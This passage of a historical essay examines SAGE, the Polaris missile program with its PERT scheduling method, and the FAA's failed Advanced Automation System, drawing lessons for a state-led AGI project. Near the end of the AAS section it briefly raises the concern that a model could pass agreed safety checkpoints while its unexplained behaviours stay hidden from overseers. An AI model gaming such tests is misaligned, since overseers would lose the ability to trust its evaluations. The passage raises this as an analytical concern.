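The best argument for SAGE, and perhaps for crash programs generally, is that it produced advances in computing that few private customers in 1952 would have paid for. Whirlwind's engineers developed magnetic core memory and much more reliable vacuum tubes. SAGE made practical use of paired computers, graphic displays and data transmission over telephone lines. The SABRE airline reservation system grew out of it. Ken Olsen designed test equipment for the project and based the first products of his company, Digital Equipment Corporation, on it. SDC alone trained more than 2,000 programmers, many of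 whom went on to manage data processing elsewhere or found companies.

However, some of these gains did not need a crash program on this scale. Edwards notes that someone at the electronics company RCA invented core memory at about the same time. MIT had the memory working in Whirlwind by August 1953, before IBM received its first production contract for SAGE. A well-funded research project might have produced much of the new technology without building blockhouses for 23 sectors. The trained programmers are a better argument for the full program, because only a production effort would have employed so many beginners.

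The lessons about managing software did not spread as well. According to the editor's note to Benington's paper, others forgot much of what the project had learned and had to rediscover it. The military copied the idea of computerized command more readily, with some 25 further systems in the late 1950s and 1960s. Earnest judged most of them useless, and Edwards saw the Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 as a repeat of SAGE with different weapons.

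This defense would be weaker for a state-led AGI project. Washington rescued Whirlwind when its only sponsor was giving up, whereas private investors already spend heavily on frontier models. SAGE's benefits also spread because programmers trained at SDC could take jobs at banks or airlines, even though the specifications were secret. Aschenbrenner's plan to move a few hundred researchers to a secure site would make such job changes much harder.

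## Polaris and the PERT planning method

Polaris, the US Navy's first ballistic missile for submarines, is the usual example of success among the urgent defense programs of the 1950s. The Navy put it to sea years before its original date, while SAGE was slipping. The program also made famous the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a way to calculate a project's likely finishing date from the order and duration of its tasks. The Defense Department later made a version of PERT compulsory, and project managers still learn it. But the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who wrote the classic study of Polaris, concluded that PERT had no direct part in building the missile. If he was right, the governments that copied PERT did not copy what made Polaris succeed.

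### The move from 1965 to 1960

The goal of Polaris was a missile with a range of more than a thousand miles that a submarine could launch while submerged (Sapolsky, *The Polaris System Development*, 1972). Such a submarine would be very hard to find, so it could survive a surprise attack and strike back. The goal seemed unachievable to many people.

In December 1955 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's senior officer, created the Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn. The office reported directly to Burke and the secretary of the Navy, bypassing the Navy's established bureaus. Its first job was to adapt an Army missile, Jupiter, for use at sea. Bob Wertheim, who joined the office in June 1956 and led its studies of the missile's payload, recalls the problems with this plan in *The Development and Evolution of the FBM System* (FBM stands for fleet ballistic missile). Jupiter's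 liquid fuel was dangerous to handle on a ship. The solid-fuel version that the Navy wanted next would have weighed over 80 tons. A submarine could have carried only four and would have had to surface to fire them. The Navy planned to have the solid-fuel version ready for evaluation by 1965.

In the summer of 1956 Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a Navy study group that a one-megaton warhead could become far lighter within five years. He asked why the Navy would put a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon. Carson Mark, of the rival Los Alamos laboratory, thought half a megaton more realistic and quoted a higher price and a longer deadline. The Navy preferred Teller's offer. Raborn's office and its contractors designed a new system in three months around a payload of less than 850 pounds, compared with Jupiter's 3,500. A submarine could now carry 16 missiles upright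 inside its hull. The secretary of defense approved Polaris in December 1956.

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the original plan called for a first operational missile in 1963 and full capability by 1965. After Sputnik launched in October 1957, the secretary of defense moved the target to October 1960. On November 15, 1960, the submarine *George Washington* left Charleston on patrol with 16 armed missiles.

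The Navy beat the 1963 date for a first missile by two to three years and missed the crash schedule by a few weeks. The laboratory describes this as five years ahead of schedule, but that compares a first patrol with the date for full capability. Even a two-year gain was remarkable for a weapon that needed a new warhead and a way to fire a rocket under water.

Wertheim thinks the office could meet the date only by doing everything in parallel. It developed competing solutions side by side, including two launch methods, one with the missile bare in the water and one with it in a shell that peeled away at the surface. It also released designs to production long before testing was complete, a practice known as concurrency. Only 5 of the first 17 test flights went as planned, and engineers could call a launch "successful" if the missile didn't explode until after it left the pad. Wertheim believes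 today's rules would probably have led to cancellation, which as far as he knows nobody considered at the time.

The cost of Polaris is harder to judge than its schedule. Sapolsky counts it among the most expensive programs the federal government had ever undertaken. Pryce (2011), who reviewed Sapolsky's book in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, writes that the program delivered the required performance on time and on cost. But staying on cost means little when the budget can grow on request. In December 1955 Burke had promised in writing, "If more money is needed, we will get it," and the contractors had cost-plus contracts that paid for a level of effort rather than a finished product. Polaris is therefore better evidence about speed than about economy.

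### What the first missile lacked

Raborn's office kept its date partly by accepting a weaker missile. Wertheim reports that schedule had overriding priority when it conflicted with performance. The goal was a range of 1,500 nautical miles, but the first version, the A-1, reached only 1,200, according to the online reference work Nuclear Companion, which calls it an interim weapon. Submarines had to stay within range of their targets, and Time's *The New Improved Polaris* reported that even a 1,500-mile range confined them to narrow waters close to Europe. The A-1's shorter range left them even less room to hide. The missile's warhead, the W47, yielded about 600 kilotons, closer to Mark's estimate than to Teller's.

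These compromises were deliberate, and the Navy soon corrected them. Wertheim says the next version, the A-2, recovered all the lost performance when it went on patrol 18 months later. That is a slight overstatement, since Nuclear Companion's *Polaris A-2 (UGM-27B)* reports that the A-2 first carried the same half-megaton warhead and got a more powerful one later.

The W47 also had an unintended fault. Weapons designers want a warhead to be "one-point safe", meaning that it will produce no nuclear yield if an accident sets off its chemical explosive at a single point. Livermore's design failed a safety test in 1958, exploding with the force of about 100 tons of TNT. The United States then stopped nuclear testing until 1961, so the laboratory could not test a safer design. Instead, it put a wire of neutron-absorbing metal inside the warhead's core to prevent a chain reaction. A small motor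 was supposed to pull the wire out as the warhead armed itself.

The wire became brittle in storage and could break or stick. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, disclosed that the mechanism failed to finish arming in a large number of the warheads sampled. They concluded that a large fraction of W47s would have been duds and that the fraction grew with age. Other estimates put it between half and three quarters. If three quarters were duds, a submarine firing all 16 of its missiles would have produced four explosions on average. Livermore had to replace the part of the warhead that starts the explosion, and according to Nuclear Companion the problem ended in 1967, more than six years after the first patrol.

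Miller and colleagues worked at Livermore and wrote to defend nuclear testing, so a fault caused by a test ban suited their argument. But the fault was in their own laboratory's weapon, which makes the admission more credible.

The Navy's leaders had been confident in the warhead. In April 1960 Burke told his admirals, in the U.S. Navy's *Polaris System Speedup* (1960), that tests had proven its nuclear device. From April to June the government built 300 warheads of an early production model, then retired them all in June because of doubts about their reliability. In May 1962 a submerged submarine fired a live missile across the Pacific, and its warhead exploded at full yield. The test did not settle the doubts, because technicians had modified the warhead before the flight and it did not necessarily represent the stockpile.

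Polaris probably deterred the Soviet Union just as well with faulty warheads, because Soviet leaders didn't know about them. So a program can meet its date, satisfy everyone who depends on it and still have a serious hidden defect for years, provided nobody has to use the product. Few software projects have that protection; air traffic controllers, for example, find out on the first morning whether a new system works.

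### How PERT works

By 1957 Raborn's office had to track a quarter of a million components, according to *How PERT Transformed Project Management* by the consulting firm Booz Allen, and far more contractors and scientists than it could easily follow. The office asked Booz Allen and Lockheed, the missile's main contractor, for help. The Navy's team presented the resulting method, PERT, in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. They wanted to know how far the work had come, whether the schedule was still believable, and how a proposed change would affect it.

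A planner first draws the project as a network. An event is a moment such as "motor test complete", and an activity is the work that leads from one event to the next. An event cannot happen until every activity leading into it is finished. Suppose one team must design, build and test a valve, in that order, and expects these steps to take 5, 6 and 3 weeks. At the same time, a second team writes the manual, which should take 10 weeks. The project ends when both teams are done.

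The planner works forward through the network to find the earliest date for each event, which gives 14 weeks for the whole project. The planner then works backward from the end to find the latest date each event can happen without delaying the project. The gap between the two dates is called slack. The manual has four weeks of slack, and the valve has none. The chain of activities that takes longest, here the valve, is the critical path. Any delay on it delays the project, so managers should put their attention and spare engineers there first.

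A research program cannot know its durations in advance, so PERT planners ask the engineers responsible for three estimates instead of one. The optimistic time, a, assumes that everything goes well. The most likely time is m, and the pessimistic time, b, assumes that nearly everything goes wrong. The planner combines them into an expected, or mean, time:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The uncertainty of each activity is its variance:

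variance = ((b − a) / 6)²

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The formulas approximate a beta distribution, a curve with fixed ends that can lean to one side, as the durations of difficult tasks usually do. Dividing the range by six comes from the bell curve, where nearly all values lie within three standard deviations of the middle. For the valve, the estimates in weeks might look like this:

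| Activity | a | m | b | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 2.78 |
| Build | 3 | 5 | 13 | 6 | 2.78 |
| Test | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1.78 |
| Critical path | | | | 14 | 7.33 |

If the activities are independent, their means and variances add. The path has a mean of 14 weeks and a standard deviation of √7.33, or about 2.7 weeks. The sum of many independent durations approximately follows a bell curve, and planners use that curve here even though three activities are too few for much precision. To find the chance of finishing in 12 weeks, the planner divides the distance from the mean by the standard deviation, which gives (12 − 14) / 2.7, or about −0.74. A standard table shows that about 23 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. For a 90 percent chance, the manager would have to promise about 17.5 weeks.

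A planner who made an ordinary schedule by adding up the most likely times would promise the valve in 11 weeks, but by these figures would have about a 13 percent chance of delivering it on time. Each estimate looks reasonable, but the total is too low because a task can run very late and can finish only a little early.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 23 percent chance of finishing in 12 weeks covers only the valve, so it is still too optimistic for the whole project. Suppose the estimates for the manual are 4, 9 and 20 weeks, which give its mean of 10. The manual then has about a 77 percent chance of being ready in 12 weeks. The project needs both, so if the two teams' delays are independent, its chance is 0.23 × 0.77, or about 18 percent. A planner who looks only at the critical path would overestimate it at 23 percent.

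The error grows quickly with the number of parallel paths. If ten independent paths each have an even chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024. Ten chains like the valve's would each have a mean of 14 weeks, but the last would typically finish after about 18. For the whole project to have an even chance of finishing on time, each path would need a 93 percent chance. A crash program runs as much work as possible in parallel, which makes the error especially large.

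Delays are rarely independent in practice, because a shortage of good engineers or a habit of optimistic guessing can affect every task at once. Shared causes would make it more likely that all ten paths finish on time, but would also make very long delays more likely. If the valve's three activities always ran early or late together, the standard deviation would rise from 2.7 weeks to 4.7, and the chance of taking more than 18 weeks would rise from 7 percent to about 20 percent.

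A standard PERT network also has no loops, so each activity happens only once. After early Polaris test flights, however, engineers repeatedly had to revisit supposedly finished work. Planners also make errors in drawing the network. *Some Possible Pitfalls in the Design and Use of PERT Networking* (1965), by a RAND researcher, describes some of these errors, including mistakes about waiting time and about updating the smaller networks that feed the main one.

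Better mathematics could fix some of this, and planners can now simulate a whole network thousands of times on a computer, but that doesn't correct estimates that people have reasons to distort. Charles Enright, who had planned missile projects at the contractor Martin, discussed the problem in Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer (1990), *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*. Martin's planners set internal dates a month or two ahead of the contract but did not want the government to see them, so they drew the official network to fit the contract dates. When the government demanded an unrealistic schedule, a company that wanted the job promised to meet it and then drew up a detailed network based on that promise.

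Enright also thought software was harder to plan than missiles. At Martin, the general manager could walk around the plant each morning and see which missile stood at which test station, but software managers have no such check. Enright described a contractor that reported its code as finished, then joined the parts, found that the displays were too slow, and had to rewrite the software, much as SAGE's programmers had rewritten parts of theirs. A PERT network for such a project shows steady progress until the parts are joined.

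### Whether PERT built Polaris

Sapolsky argued that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris. The office's technical managers resisted it at first, but stopped objecting when they realized that Raborn cared more about appearing to use the system than about using it. Officials who saw the computers, colored charts and confident briefings concluded that the office had its complicated program under control. In a passage quoted by Laufer and Jeffrey (2014), Sapolsky added that it did not matter whether the parts of the system worked or even existed, only that "certain people for a certain period of time believed that they did". That belief won the office money and priority and protected it from comptrollers and auditors.

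Robert Hamilton, an engineer at MITRE, heard much the same from the Navy itself when he and some colleagues toured the Special Projects Office to see whether the Air Force should adopt PERT. In the interview with Enright and colleagues, he recalled someone there explaining that hands-on managers got little help from PERT because they already knew their plans and problems, but that it was exceptionally valuable for presenting the program to Congress. Hamilton told this story almost two decades after the book appeared, and the book may have influenced his memory, but he had no evident stake in the argument.

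The dates also support Sapolsky's account. Raborn's office had defined the missile by late 1956, and the secretary of defense had moved the deadline before PERT was in use. PERT could therefore have helped the office keep to its plan, but it cannot explain how the plan came about. Its effect remains uncertain because nobody can rerun Polaris without it. If the charts did keep outsiders from interfering, PERT contributed to the program's success in that way. A state AGI project could also use its planning software to keep outsiders from interfering.

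Sapolsky's own explanation is mostly political. Pryce summarizes the four strategies he describes. The office persuaded decision makers that no competing weapon could do what Polaris would do. It brought possible critics into its decisions. It gave up short-term gains to keep long-term support, and it advertised new management techniques, most famously PERT. These strategies worked because few people disputed that the country needed the missile. As Wertheim remembers it, after Sputnik the program had support from the president and Congress down to the most junior employee.

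He also credits how the work was organized. Contractors competed with one another, and the office, protected from the rest of the Navy, could pursue more than one technical solution until it was clear which worked. According to Pryce, its managers were competent and did not aim for a fundamental advance in technology. Most people remember Polaris differently. The Atlantic Council notes that some see it as a miraculous combination of nuclear submarines, navigation satellites and solid-fuel missiles, and Wertheim himself speaks of breakthroughs. The disagreement is partly about standards. A one-megaton warhead by 1960 would have required a breakthrough, and Raborn's office deployed a smaller warhead.

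Wertheim adds that Raborn's staff did not punish people who brought bad news, and that reports concentrated on items that were off plan. In SAGE, by contrast, some groups hid their delays until the programmers admitted a larger one. Wertheim was proud of the program and served it for most of his career, so his description is probably flattering. But only 5 of the first 17 flights went well, so the office had plenty of bad news, and it evidently acted on it.

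Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, returned to Sapolsky's book forty years later. He agrees that PERT never played the role in Polaris that people generally claim, and asks why project management researchers had ignored this. Part of his answer is that the field stayed too close to its textbooks and techniques, and he wants more studies of how people actually run projects. He still sees three uses for planning tools that have little to do with predicting dates: they give different groups a common picture to coordinate around, they win legitimacy and trust, and they help people imagine an uncertain future as orderly. This is a more sympathetic account of the charts, since coordination is a real benefit even if the probabilities beside each event are made up.

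The strongest case for PERT is that it improved planning. Enright thought one of its great merits was that it forced planners to think through how tasks depend on each other, though he noted that production planners had always done some of this. Hamilton found it most valuable in planning and less so in controlling work already under way. Booz Allen, which helped create the method, naturally gives it more credit and presents it as the answer to a project with too many parts to follow. But the number of parts shows only that Raborn's office needed some system, not PERT in particular. Naval History and Heritage Command's *High Velocity Outcomes* instead credits the missile programs' speed to talented scientists and officers with a common vision, and argues that the Defense Department made a mistake when it tried to turn their success into procedures.

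The Department's handling of PERT supports that criticism. In the early 1960s each of the three services was testing a version called PERT/COST, which added budgets to the network, and MITRE was writing the criteria for evaluating the trials. Hamilton recalled that before anyone had much experience with the trials, the Department declared PERT/COST a great success and required it for all large programs. The Air Force let managers apply for exemptions, and they soon learned which arguments worked. In the 1970s the Department made the method optional again.

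Results were also poor where PERT should have been easy to use. *Factors Affecting the Successful Application of PERT/CPM Systems in a Government Organization* examined 18 almost identical government units whose work seemed ideal for PERT and its close relative, the critical path method. Only 4 of the 18 used the technique successfully. Of the nine factors the study identified, the two most important were the rank of the person who introduced the method and the purpose that person gave for it. This is a small sample from one organization, and success meant that a unit made the technique work, not that it finished projects sooner. But the units did similar work with the same mathematics, so the difference must lie largely in how people received the method.

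Sapolsky warned that it was uncertain how far the reasons for Polaris's success would apply elsewhere, as the Niskanen Center notes in a comparison with a newer Navy missile. A government can create a protected office and pay several contractors to compete, but it cannot simply order public agreement on a goal, which Sputnik did much to create for the Navy.

### The DX rating

A government can copy Polaris's priority status more easily than any other part of its success. Watson, in *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, a history from the laboratory that planned the system's tests, reports that the United States gave Polaris the highest national priority after Sputnik. In defense purchasing, a DX rating marks that status, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants one for an AGI program.

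The government's power to rate orders comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most military orders carry the lower DO rating, and a supplier must put them ahead of unrated commercial work. A DX order goes ahead of both. With few exceptions, a company must accept a rated order and delay its other customers if it can't otherwise meet the date. The rating also passes down the supply chain. When a missile builder with a DX rating orders gyroscopes, the gyroscope maker's order for bearings is a DX order too. Today only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can give a defense program a DX rating.

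A priority rating determines who gets parts first, but it does not by itself increase supply. Suppose a factory can build ten gyroscopes a month. A missile program with a DX rating orders seven, an aircraft program with a DO rating orders six, and an airline orders four. The missile program gets all seven, the aircraft program gets three, and the airline gets none until the factory expands or the missile program has enough. The missile program's records will show that it paid for seven gyroscopes and received them on time. The delays will appear in the aircraft program's records, if anyone traces them, so a crash program looks cheaper and better managed than it was.

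In a 1955 letter quoted by Wertheim, Burke warned Raborn that they would be disrupting many other programs, which he thought acceptable if they really achieved something. The clearest example of this disruption is the *George Washington*. The Navy built it by taking an attack submarine already under construction, the *Scorpion*, and inserting a 133-foot section into the hull for missiles. This saved Polaris the time needed to build a submarine from scratch, but the attack submarine force had to wait for its boat.

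A DX rating also helps a program less when more programs have one. After Sputnik the United States accelerated all its ballistic missile programs, and Polaris needed some of the same specialists and suppliers as the Air Force's missiles. If two DX orders need the same machine, the rating gives neither priority, and the supplier or the government has to choose on other grounds.

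## The FAA's Advanced Automation System, 1981 to 1994

The Advanced Automation System (AAS) was the first of two large attempts to replace the computers that American air traffic controllers use, and the second began in 2025. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, conceived AAS in the early 1980s, hired IBM to build it in 1988 and broke up the program in 1994. By then the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion and finished only the simplest of the system's five components.

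GAO officials followed the project from 1984, so the public record includes their warnings as well as the conclusions they reached afterward. Many of their reports share the main title *Air Traffic Control*, and only the year distinguishes them.

### What the FAA wanted

Controllers in airport towers direct aircraft on the ground and close to the runway, those in terminal facilities handle arrivals and departures within 20 to 30 miles, and those in en route centers handle the traffic between airports. In 1981 the FAA began a ten-year, $12 billion program to modernize these facilities, and AAS became its most expensive project. It would give all three types of facility new computers, software and workstations, and electronic strips would replace the paper ones on which controllers noted each flight's route and altitude.

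The FAA also planned to merge more than 230 terminal facilities and en route centers into 23. Seven terminal facilities in New York State, for example, would have moved to Nashua, New Hampshire. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1988) questioned the economics of the plan. Merging would require about $1 billion for buildings, radars and communication links, and the FAA had never directly compared merging with leaving the terminals where they were. GAO estimated that one alternative that left them in place would save more than $750 million and lose only about $200 million in benefits.

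*Advanced Automation System* (Li 1994), testimony by a GAO transportation specialist, describes the system's five components. The Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item would connect the en route centers to radars and other outside equipment. The Initial Sector Suite System (ISSS) would give those centers new workstations with color screens, and later components would reuse its hardware and software. The Terminal Advanced Automation System and the Tower Control Computer Complex would modernize the terminals and towers. The Area Control Computer Complex would replace the en route centers' main computer and run new software to predict conflicts between aircraft and propose ways to avoid them.

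Most of the expected benefits depended on that conflict software, which would let controllers grant more direct routes. The value assigned to the benefits was also somewhat questionable, because more than half of it was passengers' time, mostly in savings of under 15 minutes. For example, five minutes saved on a flight with 300 people counted as $625.

### Two phases instead of four

Federal guidance recommended that agencies acquire a major system in four phases: exploring designs, testing prototypes, developing and testing the full system, and then producing it. The FAA combined these into two, a design competition followed by a single phase of development, testing and production. It expected this to bring the new workstations into service about two years earlier. GAO warned in June 1985 that the agency would be committing itself to a $3.2 billion system before anyone had tested its performance.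 GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1986) recommended a separate phase to build and test prototypes under realistic conditions. Under pressure from Congress, the FAA added some demonstrations and limited tests but kept its two phases.

IBM and Hughes Aircraft won design contracts in August 1984, worth a combined $247 million. The cost rose to about $500 million and would have passed $600 million if the FAA had not reduced the work. The competition still did not settle the design. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1990), the FAA let both companies hold major design reviews before they had finished analyzing the requirements. IBM's analysis left out parts of the specification, including some that covered the electronic flight strips.

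The FAA chose IBM in July 1988 and signed a contract worth about $3.6 billion. Hughes protested and lost, and work began in November. IBM officials later told GAO that the FAA had fixed the schedule and hadn't let bidders propose their own. They said they had thought the schedule unrealistic but accepted the challenge. FAA officials replied that IBM had agreed to it without expressing any doubts. Both accounts could be true, since a bidder that called the schedule unrealistic might have lost to one that kept quiet.

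The FAA could also have used an outside estimate. In 1987 a consulting firm, working partly from the costs of similar systems, estimated that the contract would cost $5 billion, compared with the program office's $3.3 billion. The consultants' figure was higher mainly because they allowed for development problems, while the program office assumed there would be few.

### Cost and schedule, 1983 to 1994

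GAO's figures for AAS seem to conflict because some include $436 million of research money and others do not. The breakdown in Mead (1993), *Air Traffic Control*, reconciles them. In the table, the last two totals that include research are the published estimates plus the same $436 million.

| Date of estimate | Without research | With research | Whole system complete | First ISSS site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
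| 1983 | Not given | $2.5 billion | 1994 or 1996 | 1990 |
| 1988, IBM contract | $4.3 billion | $4.8 billion | 1998 | January 1994 |
| Early 1993 | $4.7 billion | $5.1 billion | 2002 | October 1996 |
| Late 1993 | $5.9 billion | $6.3 billion | Not given | October 1996 |
| March 1994, FAA task force | $6.9 billion (range 6.5–7.3) | $7.3 billion | As late as 2003 | June 1998 |

The cost was likely to exceed the 1988 contract by 60 percent. The estimate had nearly tripled since 1983, although the figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, which would explain part of the rise. Sources disagree on the completion date projected in 1983. Li (1993), in *Air Traffic Control*, says the FAA told Congress the system would be finished in 1994, while Mead and GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992) give 1996. By early 1993 the projected date had therefore slipped by either eight or six years.

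The totals exclude the repairs and upgrades that kept the old equipment running in the meantime. By 1998 the FAA had added four such interim projects, at a cost of about $655 million.

In July 1989, eight months after IBM started, a joint task force reported that ISSS software was at least ten months late. The official delay grew to 13 months that October, 19 months in December 1990 and 33 months in November 1992. In March 1994 the FAA's task force expected another 20 months of delay, which would put the first major component more than four years behind the contract schedule. After 64 months of work, the time remaining until the first site had fallen only from 62 months to 51.

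### Requirements that nobody could settle

IBM's air traffic control software had to work in real time, carrying out hundreds of functions every few seconds before the data went out of date. It also had to detect failures and recover without losing anything. The FAA allowed key parts of the system about three seconds of downtime a year, compared with two hours for the existing equipment. It had not prepared the statement of need that federal guidance required, so nobody had shown that controllers needed a limit 2,400 times stricter.

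This created a problem if an en route center's main computer failed. The new workstations would continue with their own copies of the flight data. When the main computer restarted, its data would differ from theirs and the two could not work together. IBM admitted to a House subcommittee in March 1993 that it did not know how to solve this. A year later, the FAA still hadn't chosen among several proposals for keeping the system running through failures and upgrades, which would cost about $350 million.

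The FAA was also undecided about simpler things. A year into the work, the FAA and IBM had about 135 unresolved questions about what ISSS should do. They cut the number to about 45 by April 1990, but the FAA was adding new requirements, such as the ability to switch over a center one sector of airspace at a time. The format of the electronic strips was still undecided in 1993.

*Advance Automation System* (1998), a post-mortem by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, gives the clearest account of why the requirements kept changing. The program's managers believed their job was to provide the best possible system for the next twenty years and more. They asked hundreds of controllers and technicians for their opinions, and the contractor treated the answers as changes to the contract. FAA officials admitted that the agency changed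 requirements with little regard for cost or schedule. The FAA had modified the contract 63 times by March 1991, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991), and more than 300 times by June 1994.

The FAA itself made the largest change in March 1993, when it gave up most of the plan to merge facilities, on which the contract had been based. It did so partly because of what would happen if a catastrophe disabled one of the 23 centers. Redesigning the terminal component to work alone would cost an estimated $100 million, and changes to ISSS would add another $100 million.

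Those two items account for only an eighth of the $1.6 billion by which the estimate had grown since 1988. Much of the rest came from underestimating the software, but the two causes are hard to separate, because programmers who don't yet know what a screen should show will write code that they later have to replace. The task force measured software "volatility", the amount of code that programmers add, change or delete to meet the requirements, at about 100 percent for ISSS, which means that on average they had to rewrite every line once.

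The government paid for this rework because most of the software was on cost-plus terms, which let IBM bill for the additional hours. The FAA had expected fixed-price terms to limit cost increases, but these applied largely to hardware such as the workstations, and the FAA postponed mass production until the software worked. The Inspector General's staff found that over 80 percent of the $1.5 billion paid under the contract was paid on cost-reimbursable terms.

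### Why the checkpoints looked better than the software

In early 1993 the FAA tried to regain control of the project. The program director began reporting directly to the head of the agency, a team moved into IBM's offices, and the two sides agreed on five informal checkpoints for ISSS. IBM passed three on time and the fourth two weeks late, and in April 1994 it expected to pass the last one a month late, which were short delays given the project's history.

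Yet IBM's own records that March listed almost 2,100 open trouble reports, in which testers describe faults. IBM classed about 800 as emergency, test-critical or high priority. The FAA's manager for ISSS thought only 400 needed fixing before formal testing.

The checkpoints required less than the contract did. For the fourth, the ISSS software had to run for 25 hours on 62 controller consoles, and IBM kept it running for 49. The contract required 210 consoles to run continuously. The test did not show whether the system would work at that size, because real-time systems often fail when the load increases, as the programmers of SAGE had discovered.

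Trouble reports could come from any part of the software, while a checkpoint was a demonstration that both sides had agreed on in advance. IBM could therefore assign its best people to a checkpoint and pass without fixing faults elsewhere. The volatility figure and the task force's forecast of another 20 months both suggested that the software was far from finished, although a high number of trouble reports can partly reflect thorough testing.

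An older measure had misled the FAA in much the same way. Programmers wrote and tested ISSS in stages called builds. In the summer of 1992 the FAA and IBM reported good progress because they had reached the last build, which made the project look nearly finished, but much of the code for the most difficult functions did not yet exist.

The FAA had too few people to check these reports. In 1990 it had about 60 headquarters employees on AAS, helped by some 340 support contractor staff, while IBM had more than 1,500. The branch that monitored software development had three staff positions in 1992, when the Volpe Center, the Department of Transportation's research center, recommended six to eight, and the FAA added two. Spending received far more scrutiny, with the Defense Contract Audit Agency issuing about 430 audit reports on the contract and questioning over $18 million of its costs, about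 1 percent of what the FAA paid.

A state-led AGI project would probably have checkpoints too, such as safety tests that a model must pass before its builders go further. A model could pass the agreed tests while engineers kept a long list of its behaviors they couldn't explain. Overseers who saw only the test results would be in the FAA's position.

### What the FAA kept and what it wrote off

In March 1994 IBM sold the division building AAS to Loral, and the head of the FAA announced that he would replace the project's senior managers. In June the agency restructured the program. The contract costs in the table are the Inspector General's estimates and include a share of common management and engineering.

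| Component | Paid | Reused | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item | $95 million | $95 million | In service at all en route centers by 1993 |
| Initial Sector Suite System | $806 million | $337 million | Reduced in scope and renamed the Display System Replacement |
| Terminal Advanced Automation System | $397 million | $21 million | Canceled; the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) took its place |
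| Tower Control Computer Complex | $96 million | $4 million | Reduced in scope, then canceled in 1997 |
| Area Control Computer Complex | $29 million | None | Canceled; the FAA later planned an interim replacement of the main computer's hardware for $160 million |

*Air Traffic Control* (Dillingham 1998), testimony by another GAO official, puts spending on the whole program, of which the contract was only part, at about $2.6 billion. Of that, the FAA salvaged $1.1 billion and wasted $1.5 billion. The Inspector General's totals are almost identical, but they don't independently confirm these figures, because both relied on rough judgments that about two-fifths of the ISSS work was reusable. The salvaged amount includes $377 million for modernizing the en route centers' buildings and nothing from the design competition. Excluding the buildings, the FAA kept less than a third of what it had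 spent.

Nobody was penalized for the failure. The FAA could have terminated the canceled components for default and pursued the contractor, but its lawyers advised against it because many FAA employees believed the agency's constant changes were partly responsible, and their testimony would have helped the contractor. The FAA and the contractors waived their claims against each other over past performance. The agency disciplined no one, since every manager with a substantial role had received a satisfactory rating or better each year.

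The FAA then reviewed which requirements were worth their cost, as it might have done in 1988, and relaxed or dropped six of them. It raised the limit on downtime to five minutes a year, which was still much stricter than the limit for the old equipment. Controllers kept their paper strips because electronic ones were too difficult and expensive to develop. The FAA also dropped the plan for each facility to be able to take over another's traffic, which had made sense only with 23 large centers.

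The Display System Replacement, which copied the existing workstations more closely, was within budget and on schedule in March 1998. The FAA planned to start using it in Seattle that October, nearly five years after the date in IBM's contract.

STARS was already in difficulty. Raytheon had won the contract in September 1996, and by February 1998 the estimated amount of software had grown by half. Each programmer was producing 130 lines of code a month, compared with the 240 assumed in the original plan. Controllers who reviewed the equipment raised 98 concerns, including a menu that covered aircraft positions. The FAA had consulted controllers constantly on AAS and ended up with muddled requirements, but hearing from them late also caused problems. Early trials with a prototype, which GAO had recommended in 1986, would have let controllers object before the code was expensive to change.

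### Were funding and procurement rules to blame?

Others concluded from the delays that a government corporation should take over air traffic control from the FAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Traffic Inc* (2015) traces the idea to a 1974 study for the controllers' union, which favored an independent corporation with assured financing. The Eno Center for Transportation's *1994 Air Traffic Control Corporation Study* (2015) records that a government committee recommended a corporation in May 1994. Supporters argued that uncertain funding and slow federal purchasing rules had hurt AAS, and that a corporation could escape both. The FAA also blamed the purchasing rules.

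A shortage of money or official support, which the U.S.-China Commission's plan for AGI would guard against, did not hold AAS back. The administration requested just over $2.9 billion for the project and received about $2.6 billion, and Congress withheld the rest largely because of the project's problems. Appropriations rose from $170 million in 1988 to $514 million in 1991, while the schedule slipped by its first 19 months.

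GAO also rejected the complaint about procurement rules. Most of those rules govern how an agency chooses a contractor, and the FAA had chosen IBM before the schedule began to slip. Hughes's protest stopped work for less than three months. Li added in 1993 that the delays had proved the FAA wrong to think that combining phases would save time. However, GAO's reply deals mainly with the years after the contract. The cost estimate had already nearly doubled by 1988, during a four-year competition in which design costs also doubled. Simpler rules might have shortened that stage, though the FAA chose to hold the competition before finishing the requirements.

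In October 1995 Congress freed the FAA from many federal procurement rules. STARS began under the new system and soon ran late, while the less ambitious Display System Replacement stayed on schedule. Two projects can't prove much, but they suggest that the difficulty of the software mattered more than the rules.

GAO blamed the project's ambition, the FAA's weak oversight of IBM and its indecision about requirements. GAO had criticized the FAA's strategy for years, so it had an interest in this verdict. But it issued its warnings of 1985 and 1986 before the project failed, which makes them better evidence than an explanation made up afterward. In 1992 the Volpe Center also reported over-optimistic schedules and unresolved requirements. The Inspector General reached the same conclusion as GAO in 1998, but relied partly on GAO's work.

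Leadership turnover was a better argument for the corporation than the ones its supporters emphasized. According to GAO's *Exempting FAA From Procurement and Personnel Rules* (1995), the FAA had seven administrators and acting administrators in the modernization program's first ten years, and five people had held its top acquisition job since 1990. GAO thought this turnover encouraged short-term initiatives and helped people avoid accountability. A corporation might have kept its managers longer, but it would still have needed someone willing to tell the controllers early on which of their requests the new system would not meet.

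## The FAA's second attempt since 2025

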